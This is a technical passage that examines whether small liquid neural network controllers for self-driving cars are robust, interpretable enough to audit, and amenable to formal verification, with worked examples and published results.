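The reasoning behind it starts from the randomness in training data. For example, a driver might steer slightly too far left in one frame for no reason. A network can reproduce this quirk smoothly by adding a gentle bump to its output around that image, but specifying where the bump belongs takes about d numbers, so doing this for n images takes about n × d parameters. A network with fewer parameters has to fit the quirks using fewer numbers per image, which makes its output change steeply somewhere.

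For the 2020 test track, three quarters of 94 minutes at 30 frames per second is about 127,000 frames, each with 46,800 numbers, so n × d is nearly 6 billion. The value of √(n·d/p) is about 272 for the NCP system, which has 80,485 parameters, and 34 for the convolutional network, which has 5,068,900. If the theorem applied directly, the NCP system's guaranteed minimum sensitivity would be eight times as high as the convolutional network's, and both networks would be far too small to be robust.

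There are good reasons to doubt that the theorem applies directly. It concerns networks that have memorised some quirks of their training data, and so fit the data more closely than its randomness would otherwise allow. Hasani stopped training when the error on separate recordings was lowest, which limits memorisation. Nobody measured how random the drivers' steering was, so it is unclear whether the NCP fit its data that closely.

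The theorem also assumes independent examples that are spread out in a particular way across many dimensions. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, and pictures of a road vary in far fewer ways than 46,800 unrelated numbers could. Suppose the recordings amounted to 1,000 distinct situations (n) that varied in 100 ways (d). Then n × d would be only 100,000, close to the NCP system's number of parameters. These figures are invented, but the result depends heavily on the real values, which nobody has established for these controllers.

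The law gives a minimum for how much a network's output changes, in the worst case, when the image changes slightly. Testing it would require searching for the small change to an image that disturbs each controller most, and none of these driving and flight tests did that. The large convolutional network's crashes don't contradict the law, because the law doesn't guarantee that a network with many parameters will be robust. It also doesn't predict what happens with random noise or on an unfamiliar patio. The Lipschitz constants that Hasani and Farsang and colleagues report don't test it either, because they measure how fast a neuron's state or a command changes over time, not how much the output changes with the image.

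## Whether fewer neurons make a decision easier to audit

Small size could help people find out why a controller steered the wrong way, even if it doesn't make the controller robust. The researchers who built the 19-neuron NCP say they can identify each cell's role in a driving decision, which is why they put "auditable autonomy" in the title of their 2020 paper. Hasani writes that he uses "interpretability" and "auditability" interchangeably. But an audit also needs a record, a criterion and access for outsiders, so knowing each cell's role would help only with finding the cause.

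To get from a small circuit to an explained decision, the argument needs five premises:

1. A person can inspect every neuron in the control circuit.
2. Each neuron's activity stands for something that a person can name.
3. The neurons that people inspect carry the decision.
4. If a neuron's activity follows the road, the neuron helps to cause the steering.
5. What holds for keeping a car in its lane also holds in traffic.

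### Following 19 neurons by hand

Software can record every number in a network of any size, so a log of the 64-neuron LSTM would be as complete as a log of the NCP. The NCP's advantage is that a person can view all 19 of its curves on one page.

Predicting what the curves will do next is much harder. The circuit performs 1,518 synapse calculations for each camera frame. A person who needed half a minute per calculation would take nearly 13 hours to work through a single frame, which lasts a thirtieth of a second. Taking one time step per frame instead of six would cut this to about two hours but make the result less accurate.

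A person might hope to predict the behaviour roughly, without doing the sums. Feedback makes this difficult even with two neurons. Suppose that two command neurons have a time constant of 1 second and receive the same input, which pulls each of them towards 1 with a strength of 4 per second. On its own, each would settle at 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8. Now add an inhibitory synapse in each direction. Once the sending neuron is above 0.4, its synapse pulls the other neuron towards 0 with a strength of 20 per second. If the first neuron is at 0.8, the second settles at

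4 / (1 + 4 + 20) = 0.16

That is below 0.4, so the second neuron hardly affects the first, which stays at 0.8. The reverse is equally stable, with the second neuron at 0.8 and the first at 0.16. The same input can therefore produce two different results, depending on which neuron became active first. The trained steering circuit may not contain such a pair, but an engineer would have to run it to find out.

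The first premise is therefore true in a limited sense. People can look at every neuron and experiment with it, but they can't predict the steering by reading 19 coupled equations.

### What the activity plots show

The 2020 study plotted the cells' activity during drives and applied principal-component analysis, a standard way of summarising many measurements with a few. The first component is the weighted sum of the neurons' activities that varies most during the drive. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If two neurons always rise and fall together by the same amount, for example, the first component weights them equally, and one curve can replace both.

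*Exploring Latent Pathways* (Bairouk, Maras and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result as showing that individual neurons specialise in parts of the steering task, such as driving straight or turning. But a component is a mixture of neurons, so it can have an obvious meaning even if none of its neurons do. Hasani's dissertation puts the analysis under the heading "Global network dynamics", which describes it better.

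Labeling a neuron "turning" describes what the car does without explaining why. A neuron that becomes active in left-hand bends could be responding to the edge of the road, a row of trees or the car's own recent motion. On a road where these occur together, a plot of the neuron's activity would look much the same in all three cases.

### From a neuron to a list of rules

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, replaced the visual impression with a procedure. Hasani was a member of this team too. They trained several networks to follow a lane in the VISTA simulator, using roughly 200,000 pairs of images and commands, and analysed each network in these steps:

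1. Let the network drive, and log each neuron's activity together with the car's true state. The state includes its speed, its heading, its distance from the middle of the lane, the angle between the car and the lane (the heading error) and the curvature of the road.
2. For each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts the activity from the state. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the speed is above 7.45. Each path through the tree gives a rule about when the neuron has a certain level of activity.
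3. Fit a second model that works backwards from the activity to the path. This step is necessary because a car on a real road may not have access to its true state.

The NCP in these tests had 20 interneurons, 8 command neurons and 2 motor neurons, one each for steering and speed, so it was a different circuit from the 2020 one. Wang and colleagues analysed only the eight command neurons. One of these has two simple rules, one for heading errors above 0.05 and one for errors at or below it. If the angle is in radians, the threshold is about 3 degrees.

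Most of the others are harder to name. Only two of the eight neurons have rules that use a single measurement. The rules for one neuron combine heading, speed, heading error and position in the lane, and the method found no rules for another. The second premise therefore holds for only some of the neurons in this circuit.

### Measuring disentanglement

If each neuron responds to one distinct factor, the network is disentangled and a person can interpret its neurons one at a time. Researchers usually measure disentanglement with images whose factors they know, such as the colour and shape of an object. Nobody knows in advance which factors a driving network will use, so Wang and colleagues treated the paths through the decision trees as the factors and calculated three scores.

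The variance score measures how much a neuron's activity varies among moments that belong to the same path. The NCP's score of 0.0068 corresponds to a typical spread of about 8 per cent of the neuron's range, and the LSTM's score of 0.0172 to about 13 per cent.

The mutual information gap measures whether one neuron stands out as the indicator of a factor. Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and entropy, written H, is the uncertainty at the start. Leaving out a correction for factors that overlap, the gap for one factor is

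gap = [I(best neuron; factor) − I(second-best neuron; factor)] / H(factor)

A factor that is present half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If the best neuron provides 0.6 bits of information about it and the second-best provides 0.2, the gap is 0.4. If the two are equally informative, the gap is zero, however much information each provides.

Modularity uses the same table of information, but scores each neuron on whether it is informative about only one factor. The formula squares the information about the other factors, so small amounts barely lower the score. A neuron with 0.5 bits of information about its main factor and 0.1 bits about each of the others still scores 1 − 0.1²/0.5² = 0.96.

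These are the results for driving. The last column gives the share of the route that each network covered without a crash.

| Network | Variance (lower is better) | Information gap | Modularity | Rules per neuron | Route covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0124 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 4.88 | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.0158 | 0.161 | 0.980 | 3.88 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.0172 | 0.195 | 0.985 | 4.25 | 1.00 |
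| ODE-RNN | 0.0151 | 0.159 | 0.977 | 5.25 | 0.42 |
| CfC | 0.0191 | 0.139 | 0.968 | 5.50 | 0.99 |
| NCP | 0.0068 | 0.390 | 0.977 | 4.12 | 1.00 |

The NCP's information gap is twice the LSTM's, which is good evidence that its neurons are less entangled. The LSTM has the best modularity, but the scores are too close for this to mean much. The GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, needs the fewest rules.

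The rule counts are less informative than they look. Wang and colleagues limited every tree to three questions in a row, so the rules stay short however complicated the neuron is. A neuron also counts as having one rule when the method finds none, as the averages in the table show. Such neurons make the explanation look simpler, but they should count as failures to explain.

The paper doesn't report how much the driving scores vary between training runs. For a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, the team did five runs per network and also tried different settings for the trees. The NCP had the largest information gap in most cases, but when every path had to cover at least a fifth of the data, the fully connected network had a larger gap than the NCP (0.380 versus 0.343).

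A further test raises doubts about using the rules during an audit. The team inferred rules from the neurons' activity and checked what share of the rules' conditions were true of the car at that moment. The share was 60 per cent for the NCP and 62 per cent for the GRU. A condition that holds half the time would score 50 per cent by chance, so the rules are a poor guide to what was happening at a particular moment, even if they describe the neuron reasonably well on average.

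### Whether the rules help people

In a small user study, ten people saw the camera image and the rules inferred from the neurons, then predicted which of two steering angles the network would choose. The two angles had opposite signs, and random guessing would be right half the time. Participants were right on 64.8 per cent of 62 questions about the NCP and 60.3 per cent of 62 about other networks, a difference of fewer than three questions per person. They marked the rules as unhelpful in 3 per cent of the NCP questions and 19 per cent of the others.

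Wang and colleagues conclude that the rules help people understand the networks' decisions. But the participants could see the road, so if it curved left, they could guess without reading any rules that the network would steer left. No group saw only the image. The team calls the study minimal and relies mainly on earlier research, in which people answered faster and were more satisfied when explanations were short and introduced few new concepts.

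In the driving test, networks with a larger information gap tended to need fewer and shorter rules. The rank correlations were between 0.66 and 0.77, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. However, the comparison involved only six networks, and both quantities come from the same decision trees, so it can't replace a test with people.

### Few neurons or the right neurons?

In the driving tests, Wang and colleagues interpreted eight neurons in each network, so the number of neurons can't explain the differences between the scores. Having only eight also doesn't guarantee a large information gap, since the CfC network didn't have one.

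Farsang and Grosu made a similar comparison with nine types of network, each with 19 fully connected neurons. They let the networks drive one kilometre in simulation, in summer and in winter, and plotted the activity of individual neurons along the road. All nine types, including the LSTM, were interpretable to some degree because their neurons' activity roughly matched the bends. The neurons of the LTC and LRC networks changed more smoothly and matched the road better.

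They measured this as the absolute correlation between each neuron's activity and the network's steering output, which follows the road closely. The average correlation was between 0.65 and 0.77 in the LTC and LRC networks, and between 0.32 and 0.53 in the others. It varied widely among neurons in the same network, with standard deviations of around 0.3.

These results suggest that the type of neuron matters and that sparse wiring isn't necessary, but correlation with the steering command is a questionable measure of interpretability. If all 19 neurons were exact copies of the steering command, the average correlation would be 1 and the plots would match every bend, but nobody could learn from them why the car turned. The information gap would be zero because no neuron would stand out. A neuron that became active only when there was an obstacle in the lane would be very useful to an investigator,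 but it would have a low correlation on a normal drive.

Farsang and Grosu also offer the most direct support for small networks. They found that the simpler types of network became less interpretable when given more neurons, so that all types had about the same number of parameters. In their view, a network with few neurons has to learn more meaningful features in each one. This is plausible, but they give no figures for the larger networks.

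A large network can also score well. Wang and colleagues applied their method to 128 neurons from a transformer that controlled a simulated cheetah. Its variance score of 0.007 and modularity of 0.981 were both slightly better than the NCP's on the same task, but its information gap was lower, 0.167 against 0.216. The larger network also produced more rules for a person to read. The team reduced that number by working with a few principal components, ten of which captured 82 per cent of the variation, but did not settle how much information this loses.

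An investigator has less to examine in a network with fewer neurons, which helps when time is limited. How clearly each neuron's activity corresponds to something identifiable seems to depend more on the type of network than on the number of neurons.

### What the head leaves out

The control circuit can respond only to the 32 numbers that the convolutional head outputs. If those numbers are the same for a road with a tyre on it as for a clear road, an investigator could examine all 19 neurons, find that each worked correctly, and still not know why the car hit the tyre.

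The third premise is therefore only partly true. The steering command has to pass through the 19 neurons, but the head may already have determined which parts of the input to ignore.

Bairouk and colleagues, a team from Capgemini Engineering and MIT that again included Hasani, tried to solve this problem by replacing the head. They used a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses the image into 32 numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder tries to redraw the image from them. A 19-neuron NCP steers using the same 32 numbers. Training minimises

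L = 0.1 · L_image + 0.001 · L_order + 0.066 · L_steering

where L_image is the squared difference between the original image and the redrawn one, and L_steering is the steering error, with more weight on sharp turns. L_order keeps the latent variables close to a standard bell curve, which makes them easier to compare and to vary.

An investigator can use the decoder to see roughly what the 32 numbers contain. If the tyre is missing from the redrawn image, the control circuit may never have received any sign of it. Using the decoder is better than attaching an extra output that labels objects, because the steering and the redrawn image depend on the same 32 numbers.

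But the training does little to make the encoder preserve a tyre. A tyre that covers 6 by 6 pixels accounts for only 108 of the 46,800 numbers in a frame. If the decoder replaces it with asphalt and each of these numbers is wrong by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared error is 108 × 0.25 = 27. If the whole picture is slightly blurred, so that every number is wrong by 0.05, the squared error is 46,800 × 0.0025 = 117. Sharpening the rest of the picture, such as the grass, would therefore reduce the error more than drawing the tyre. The steering term could make up for this, but only if the recordings include drivers who steered around such objects.

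The redrawn image can also mislead. The decoder may leave out the tyre even though the encoder kept a trace of it, or draw the tyre even though it had no effect on the NCP's output.

### Varying one latent variable at a time

To find out what each latent variable represents, Bairouk and colleagues wrote a tool that raises it by two standard deviations, lowers it by the same amount, and decodes both versions into images. The tool subtracts one image from the other and keeps the 10% of pixels with the highest values. Another network then labels these pixels, for example as road or vehicle. In some cases the highlighted areas were road edges or the outlines of vehicles.

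The tool keeps a tenth of the pixels even if the variable barely affects the picture, so a variable that represents nothing could still get a label such as "road".

The tool also passes the altered numbers to the NCP and calculates an impact score for each latent variable:

impact = (|y₋ − y₀| + |y₊ − y₀| + |y₊ − y₋|) / 3

Here y₀ is the normal steering command, and y₊ and y₋ are the commands after raising and lowering the variable. If the three commands are 2, 3 and 1.5, the impact is (0.5 + 1 + 1.5)/3 = 1. The score measures how much changing the variable affects the steering, so it comes much closer to what an investigator needs than a correlation, which measures only how closely the two vary together.

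The impact scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 in the 10% of cases where the network steered worst, but stayed between 0 and 0.5 where it steered best. The effect of one variable fluctuated especially widely, and Bairouk and colleagues suggest that this variable might reflect critical features such as unexpected obstacles. A simpler explanation is that the worst errors came in sharp bends, where the steering commands are larger and small changes to the input have more effect.

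The new head made the steering less accurate. The NCP's test error on recorded driving was 4.67, 45 per cent higher than the 3.22 it had with a convolutional head in the 2020 study. An LSTM with the new head had an error of 4.70 with 64 neurons and 6.75 with 19, so the NCP made good use of its few neurons. The controller never drove a car, even in simulation, and the tests didn't measure whether anyone could use the decoder to find a missed object. The design is a promising answer to the problem of the head, but its benefit for an audit is still unproven.

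### Removing neurons

A neuron's activity can track the road perfectly without affecting the steering. Testing whether it affects the steering requires an intervention in Pearl's sense, which means changing the neuron's activity and observing what happens.

Wang and colleagues did this with the driving NCP. They removed one command neuron at a time and let the network drive again:

| Neuron | Measurements in its rules | Route covered without it |
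|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heading, heading error | 0.24 |
| 1 | Heading error | 0.07 |
| 2 | Heading, heading error | 0.09 |
| 3 | Speed, position in lane | 1.00 |
| 4 | Speed | 0.97 |
| 5 | Position in lane, speed, heading error | 0.29 |
| 6 | Heading, speed, heading error, position in lane | 0.03 |
| 7 | None found | 1.00 |

Neurons 1 and 4 are the easiest to name, since each depends on a single measurement. The car could hardly drive without neuron 1, but removing neuron 4 made little difference. Neuron 6, the most important, has the most mixed set of rules. A clear meaning therefore doesn't indicate that a neuron contributes to the decision, so the fourth premise fails.

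The rules did help the team choose which neurons to test. The team suspected that neurons 3 and 4 mattered little because they mostly followed speed, which isn't essential for staying in a lane, and that neuron 7 mattered little because it followed nothing in particular. The tests confirmed that all three mattered little.

However, the crash after neuron 1 was removed shows only that the circuit depends on that neuron, not that it uses it as a signal of heading error. A more specific test would set the neuron to the value it normally has when the car points too far to one side, and check whether the car steers back. Removing neurons one at a time can also miss a role that two neurons share. Neurons 3 and 4 both follow speed, so each might take over when the other is gone, and a test would have to remove both.

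Small size is a clear advantage here because there are fewer combinations of neurons to test. The 2020 NCP has 18 neurons to remove singly, not counting the motor neuron, and 153 pairs. A 64-neuron LSTM has 64 single neurons and 2,016 pairs. If each test takes 100 drives of ten seconds, as in this study, testing every neuron and pair takes about 48 hours of simulated driving for the NCP and 24 days for the LSTM. A company with many computers could run either set, but the difference grows quickly for groups of three or more.

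### Are liquid networks causal?

Researchers in the programme make a stronger claim that, if true, would reduce the need for such tests. Hasani writes that LTC networks form a dynamic causal model and can learn causal relationships directly from training data. Wang and colleagues attribute the robustness of NCPs to "their ability to capture the true cause and effect" of a task. They cite *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (2021), by Vorbach and others in the programme, as support.

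Neuroscientists developed dynamic causal models to describe how a stimulus affects regions of the brain and changes the influence of one region on another. The LTC equation has a similar structure, because the input both pushes a neuron's state towards a level and changes how quickly the state responds.

The LTC equation describes causes within the circuit by specifying how a neuron's state changes if someone changes its input. An LSTM's formulas do this too. But an auditor wants to know about causes on the road, and nothing in the LTC equation stops a network from responding to the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example instead of the pedestrian.

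An LTC network might still be more likely to rely on the right cue, for example because its short memory makes old cues less useful. The drone flights by Chahine and colleagues are the best evidence for this, but the LTC version had mixed results. A network can also do well in a new place without having learned the true cause.

De Haan and colleagues' experiment with the tennis-like game would be a more direct test. Researchers could add a misleading symbol to the training images, train an LTC network and an LSTM on them, and see which still performs well when its own actions control the game. Until the LTC network passes such a test, an auditor shouldn't treat the word "causal" as evidence about an individual decision.

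### From an empty lane to a busy street

The 2020 study tested only lane keeping. The rules Wang and colleagues extracted involve only the car, the lane and the road. They can't include a cyclist because the list of measurements didn't include cyclists. The team acknowledges that people choose this list in advance and that it may not cover what the network has learned.

Driving in traffic can involve tracking more quantities than a very small network has neurons. Describing one pedestrian's movement takes at least four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Ten road users take at least 40, before counting traffic lights, signs and lane markings. If each neuron represents one quantity, 19 neurons aren't enough. If the quantities are spread across several neurons, a person can no longer name what each neuron represents. Designers could add neurons or combine several small circuits,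 and Farsang and Grosu plan to build networks from modules. But every addition gives the investigator more to read and more combinations to test.

Even simple tasks show this growth. For the pendulum, which has two measurements, the rules for the NCP's four command neurons contained 26 conditions. For the simulated cheetah, which has 17 measurements, the rules for ten neurons contained 81. A fully connected network's rules contained 39 and 171 conditions, so the NCP's rules were easier to read on both tasks, but they still became about three times as long.

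Wang and colleagues point out that the rules also describe only single moments. Explaining a sequence such as "The car slowed down, waited for the pedestrian to hesitate, and then drove on" would need rules that refer to time.

### Using the tree as the controller

A designer could instead let a decision tree control the car, which avoids the problem that the rules only approximate the neurons. Paleja and colleagues proposed such controllers for autonomous driving in 2022 under the name interpretable continuous control trees. The questions in the tree lead to a short formula, which calculates the command. For example, if the gap to the car ahead is below 30 metres, the formula might be

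acceleration = 0.2 × (gap − 15) − 0.8 × closing speed

With a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, the car would slow down at 0.6 m/s². Anyone can check this by hand and see which number to change if the car brakes too late.

Such a tree with seven questions of two numbers each and eight formulas of three numbers each has 38 numbers in total (7 × 2 + 8 × 3), compared with 1,065 parameters in the NCP's control circuit. Unlike the NCP, it is also simulatable in Lipton's sense.

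However, the tree needs the gap and the closing speed as inputs, so another component has to extract them from the camera image. If that component misses the car ahead, the tree will calculate the wrong acceleration even if its rules are correct. An NCP can learn from features that nobody has named, which makes it more flexible but also harder to read. When a few reliable measurements are enough for the task, the tree is the better choice for an auditor.

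### Auditing one steering error

Suppose the 19-neuron controller is driving the 2020 test car along a straight road through the forest. A shadow falls across the road, the car veers to the right, and the safety driver steers it back. An investigator wants to find out why the car veered.

The record is easy to keep. For each frame, it must include the image, the 32 features, the states of the 19 neurons, the command, the software version and the circuit's wiring. The features and states add up to 51 numbers per frame, or about 92,000 per minute, which is very little data compared with the images.

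The investigator can also easily replay the error by loading the 19 states from just before it and running the network from there. The LSTM would need 128 numbers, two for each of its 64 neurons, but the smaller network is hardly any easier to replay.

Finding the cause takes several experiments. The investigator removes the shadow from the images and runs the replay again. If the car now stays straight, the shadow contributed to the swerve. The investigator then gives the control circuit the features from the edited images, keeps everything else unchanged, and restores the original features one by one. This might reveal that two of the 32 features account for most of the swerve. Similar tests on the neurons might show that the signal passed through one interneuron and two command neurons. With so few neurons, the investigator can test all of them and draw the route on a sheet of paper.

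That would be a more detailed account than anyone is likely to produce for a network with millions of parameters. But it starts from two unnamed features, and the reason the head reacted to the shadow is still somewhere among its 79,420 parameters. The engineers would probably have to retrain the network on more examples with shadows rather than correct a single rule.

The criteria for judging a driving decision also can't come from the neurons. Someone has to decide how far a car may drift before it counts as an error, and whether a brief swerve on an empty road is acceptable.

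The small size of the whole system would help an outside investigator. At four bytes per parameter, the NCP and its head fit into a file of about 320 kilobytes. The developer could hand this file over with the recordings, and the investigator could run it on an ordinary laptop instead of asking the company for a playback, as the NTSB did with Uber. The LSTM system from the same study would be nearly as convenient, at about 420 kilobytes.

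## Whether small controllers can be formally verified

Replaying one steering error tells an investigator about a single moment on a single road. Formal verification is more ambitious, because it tries to prove something about every input in a defined set at once. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, write such a claim roughly like this:

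if x is in X, then f(x) is not in Y

Here f is the network, X is a set of inputs, and Y is a set of outputs that people consider unsafe. For a driving network, X might contain every version of one camera image in which no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent of its range, and Y might contain every steering command for a turn with a radius under 50 metres. An engineer could test a million of those versions and still miss one that makes the car swerve, whereas a proof covers them all. But the proof doesn't cover images outside X, and people still have to decide what belongs in Y.

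### A proof with two neurons

Suppose a network has one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons whose outputs it adds up:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron can reach. Each of the two neurons lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2 for y, which isn't good enough. The true maximum is 1, because whenever one neuron is positive the other is zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as if both could reach 1 at the same time.

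The engineer can fix this by splitting the problem at x = 0. When x is negative or zero, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is positive, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. This proves that y stays below 1.5.

A split settles whether a neuron is on or off. One split was enough here because the two neurons switch at the same point. In a larger network, every neuron may need its own split, and each split can double the number of cases. A network with 19 such neurons has up to 2¹⁹ = 524,288 on/off combinations, which a computer can work through. With 300 neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

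Good tools avoid most of these splits. A neuron that stays on for every input in the set doesn't need one. Tools can also bound a neuron with a straight line instead of a single number. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and proves that y is at most 1, without any split. The lines work better than intervals here because they retain both neurons' dependence on x.

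### Hard in theory, often manageable in practice

"Reluplex" (2017), which introduced an early verification tool of the same name, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that could verify every such network quickly could also be used to solve a large family of other hard problems quickly, and nobody knows of one.

In one of these puzzles, 3-SAT, the solver has to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause such as "a or b or not c" is easy to turn into a neuron. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Adding up one such neuron per clause gives a network whose output can reach 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. (Further neurons have to rule out inputs between 0 and 1.)

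This result concerns the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all 100 of the contest's networks built from 3-SAT puzzles, with about 100 seconds for each. The puzzles had up to 100 variables.

Reluplex was tested on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn instructions to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, which describe the aircraft's state. The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 verification problems for these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Better algorithms and graphics processors both contributed to the improvement.

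### How large a network the tools can handle

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, did on some of them. A question counts as solved if the tool proves the claim or finds a counterexample, an input for which the claim is false.

| Network | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
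| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed. The tool solved every question about VGG-16, the largest network, but only 62 per cent of those about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The transformer questions were harder, partly because their proposers had removed the easy ones and partly because they allowed a small change to every pixel, while some VGG-16 questions allowed changes to only one. Transformers also multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input, and these operations are harder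 to bound than ReLU.

The NCP driving system has 80,485 parameters including its head, which is well within the range of sizes in the competition. However, this count understates the work of verifying it, because a convolutional layer uses the same few weights at many positions. The first layer of Kim and Canny's head applies 24 neurons at 3,200 positions, producing 76,800 outputs. If the neurons are ReLUs, each of these outputs can be on or off separately, whereas an ACAS Xu network has 300 such outputs.

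### Who checks the verifier

Verification tools can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN had one such answer. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, but the proposers had removed most questions with counterexamples, so this test was very unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT had ten faulty answers elsewhere.

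A subtler problem is that many tools model the controller in exact arithmetic, but the computer in a car rounds the result of every calculation. A command that is just inside the limit in the proof could therefore be just outside it on the road. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit.

The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs in full. An independent auditor could then check a proof with a simpler program instead of trusting the tool that found it.

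### Neurons that change continuously

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves an LTC network. Most of them treat a network as a fixed chain of calculations from input to output, but an LTC neuron's state follows a differential equation. This state is the solution of an initial value problem, as *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) explains, so it depends on the neuron's initial state and all the input since then. A proof has to cover every state the network could reach at each moment. Reachability analysis calculates these sets of states.

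For a single neuron, this is manageable by hand. Take the LTC neuron from earlier, with a time constant of 1 second and signals that pull it towards 1. Suppose that its state starts somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2, and that the strength of the pull can vary in any way between 0 and 4 per second. The state rises fastest from 0.2 if the pull stays at 4, and falls fastest from 0.1 if the pull stays at 0. After 0.2 seconds, these extremes are

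0.8 − 0.6·e^(−1) = 0.58 and 0.1·e^(−0.2) = 0.08

Whatever the input does, the state is therefore between 0.08 and 0.58.

With 19 neurons, each pull depends on the states of other neurons, so exact formulas like these no longer work. Instead, a tool encloses the possible states in a simple shape, such as a box or a ball, which is usually slightly too large. The next step starts from the whole shape, including states the circuit could never reach. If each step widened the shape by an extra 2 per cent and nothing shrank it, after 180 steps, or one second of driving in Hasani's system, it would be about 35 times as wide as it should be. The leak in each LTC neuron works against this growth by pulling different states closer together, but whether it is strong enough depends on the trained circuit.

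Several tools can analyse networks of this general kind. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, encloses the reachable states of networks defined by differential equations, using a method from *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022). GoTube (2021), which members of the liquid-network programme helped to develop, and the related *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020) give a guarantee that holds only with a chosen probability. GoTube follows a sample of starting states and estimates statistically how wide a tube around them must be. With a probability of 99 per cent, up to one tube in a hundred could be too narrow, so a developer who needs a thousand tubes should choose a higher probability.

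GoTube's tests included a simulated cart that balances a pole under the control of an LTC network. The method can therefore handle a small liquid controller, at least when the controller's inputs are a few meaningful measurements instead of a camera image.

A proof about the equation also doesn't fully cover the software in the car, which approximates the solution in small steps. In the earlier example, Hasani's solver gave 0.502 where the exact value was 0.506. A verifier has to add a margin for such errors or analyse the solver's steps as layers of a long network. The CfC version of the neuron needs no solver, so a general-purpose tool could treat each update as an ordinary calculation. CfC neurons may well be easier to verify than LTC neurons for this reason, although they are harder to interpret.

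### Nobody can define the set of road images

An engineer can easily define X for the pole on its cart by giving a range for each measurement. Defining X is the main obstacle to verifying a system that uses a camera. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of real images that a system might encounter.

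Each frame in Hasani's system consists of 46,800 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, there are about 10^112,700 possible frames, nearly all of which look like static. If X includes all of them, the proof will probably fail because of some pattern that no camera will ever record. If X includes only small changes to a recorded image, a proof may succeed, but it won't cover the same road in the rain, or even the view from one metre further along.

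Katz and colleagues tried to get around this by replacing the camera with a second neural network. Their controller steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second, using a camera on its right wing. The images are tiny, with 8 by 16 grey pixels. From each image, the controller estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A simple formula then gives the steering angle:

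φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The verification works as follows:

1. Train a network called a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It receives p, θ and two further numbers that account for other differences, such as how much of a painted dash is visible, and draws a matching image.
2. Connect the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
3. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
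4. For each cell, use a verification tool to find the smallest and largest steering angle that the combined network can produce.
5. From these angles and the equations of motion, work out which cells the aircraft could be in at the next time step. Repeat this to find out whether it could ever leave the runway.

For example, one cell might cover positions from 1.00 to 1.17 metres and headings from 2.00 to 2.47 degrees. If a time step lasts one second, the aircraft moves sideways by between 5·sin(2.00°) = 0.17 and 5·sin(2.47°) = 0.22 metres. It ends up between 1.17 and 1.39 metres from the centre line, and the program marks every cell that overlaps this range. Because the program marks whole cells, it may include positions that the aircraft can't reach. The aircraft is therefore safe if the program finds no route off the runway, but the result is inconclusive if it finds one.

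Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. These results apply to closed-loop driving, which makes them much more useful than a result about a single image.

### What the generator leaves out

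Katz and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, they calculated the distance between each training image and the most similar image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from white to black. The comparison showed that another version of the generator mostly drew the runway between the painted dashes and left out the dashes.

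But the training images came from a simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway. The comparison can't show that the generator produces no snow, because the training images didn't include any. A small distance doesn't prove safety either, since a small difference between two images could still change the steering. Katz and colleagues suggest also allowing small changes to the generated images, so that the proof would cover a margin around each one.

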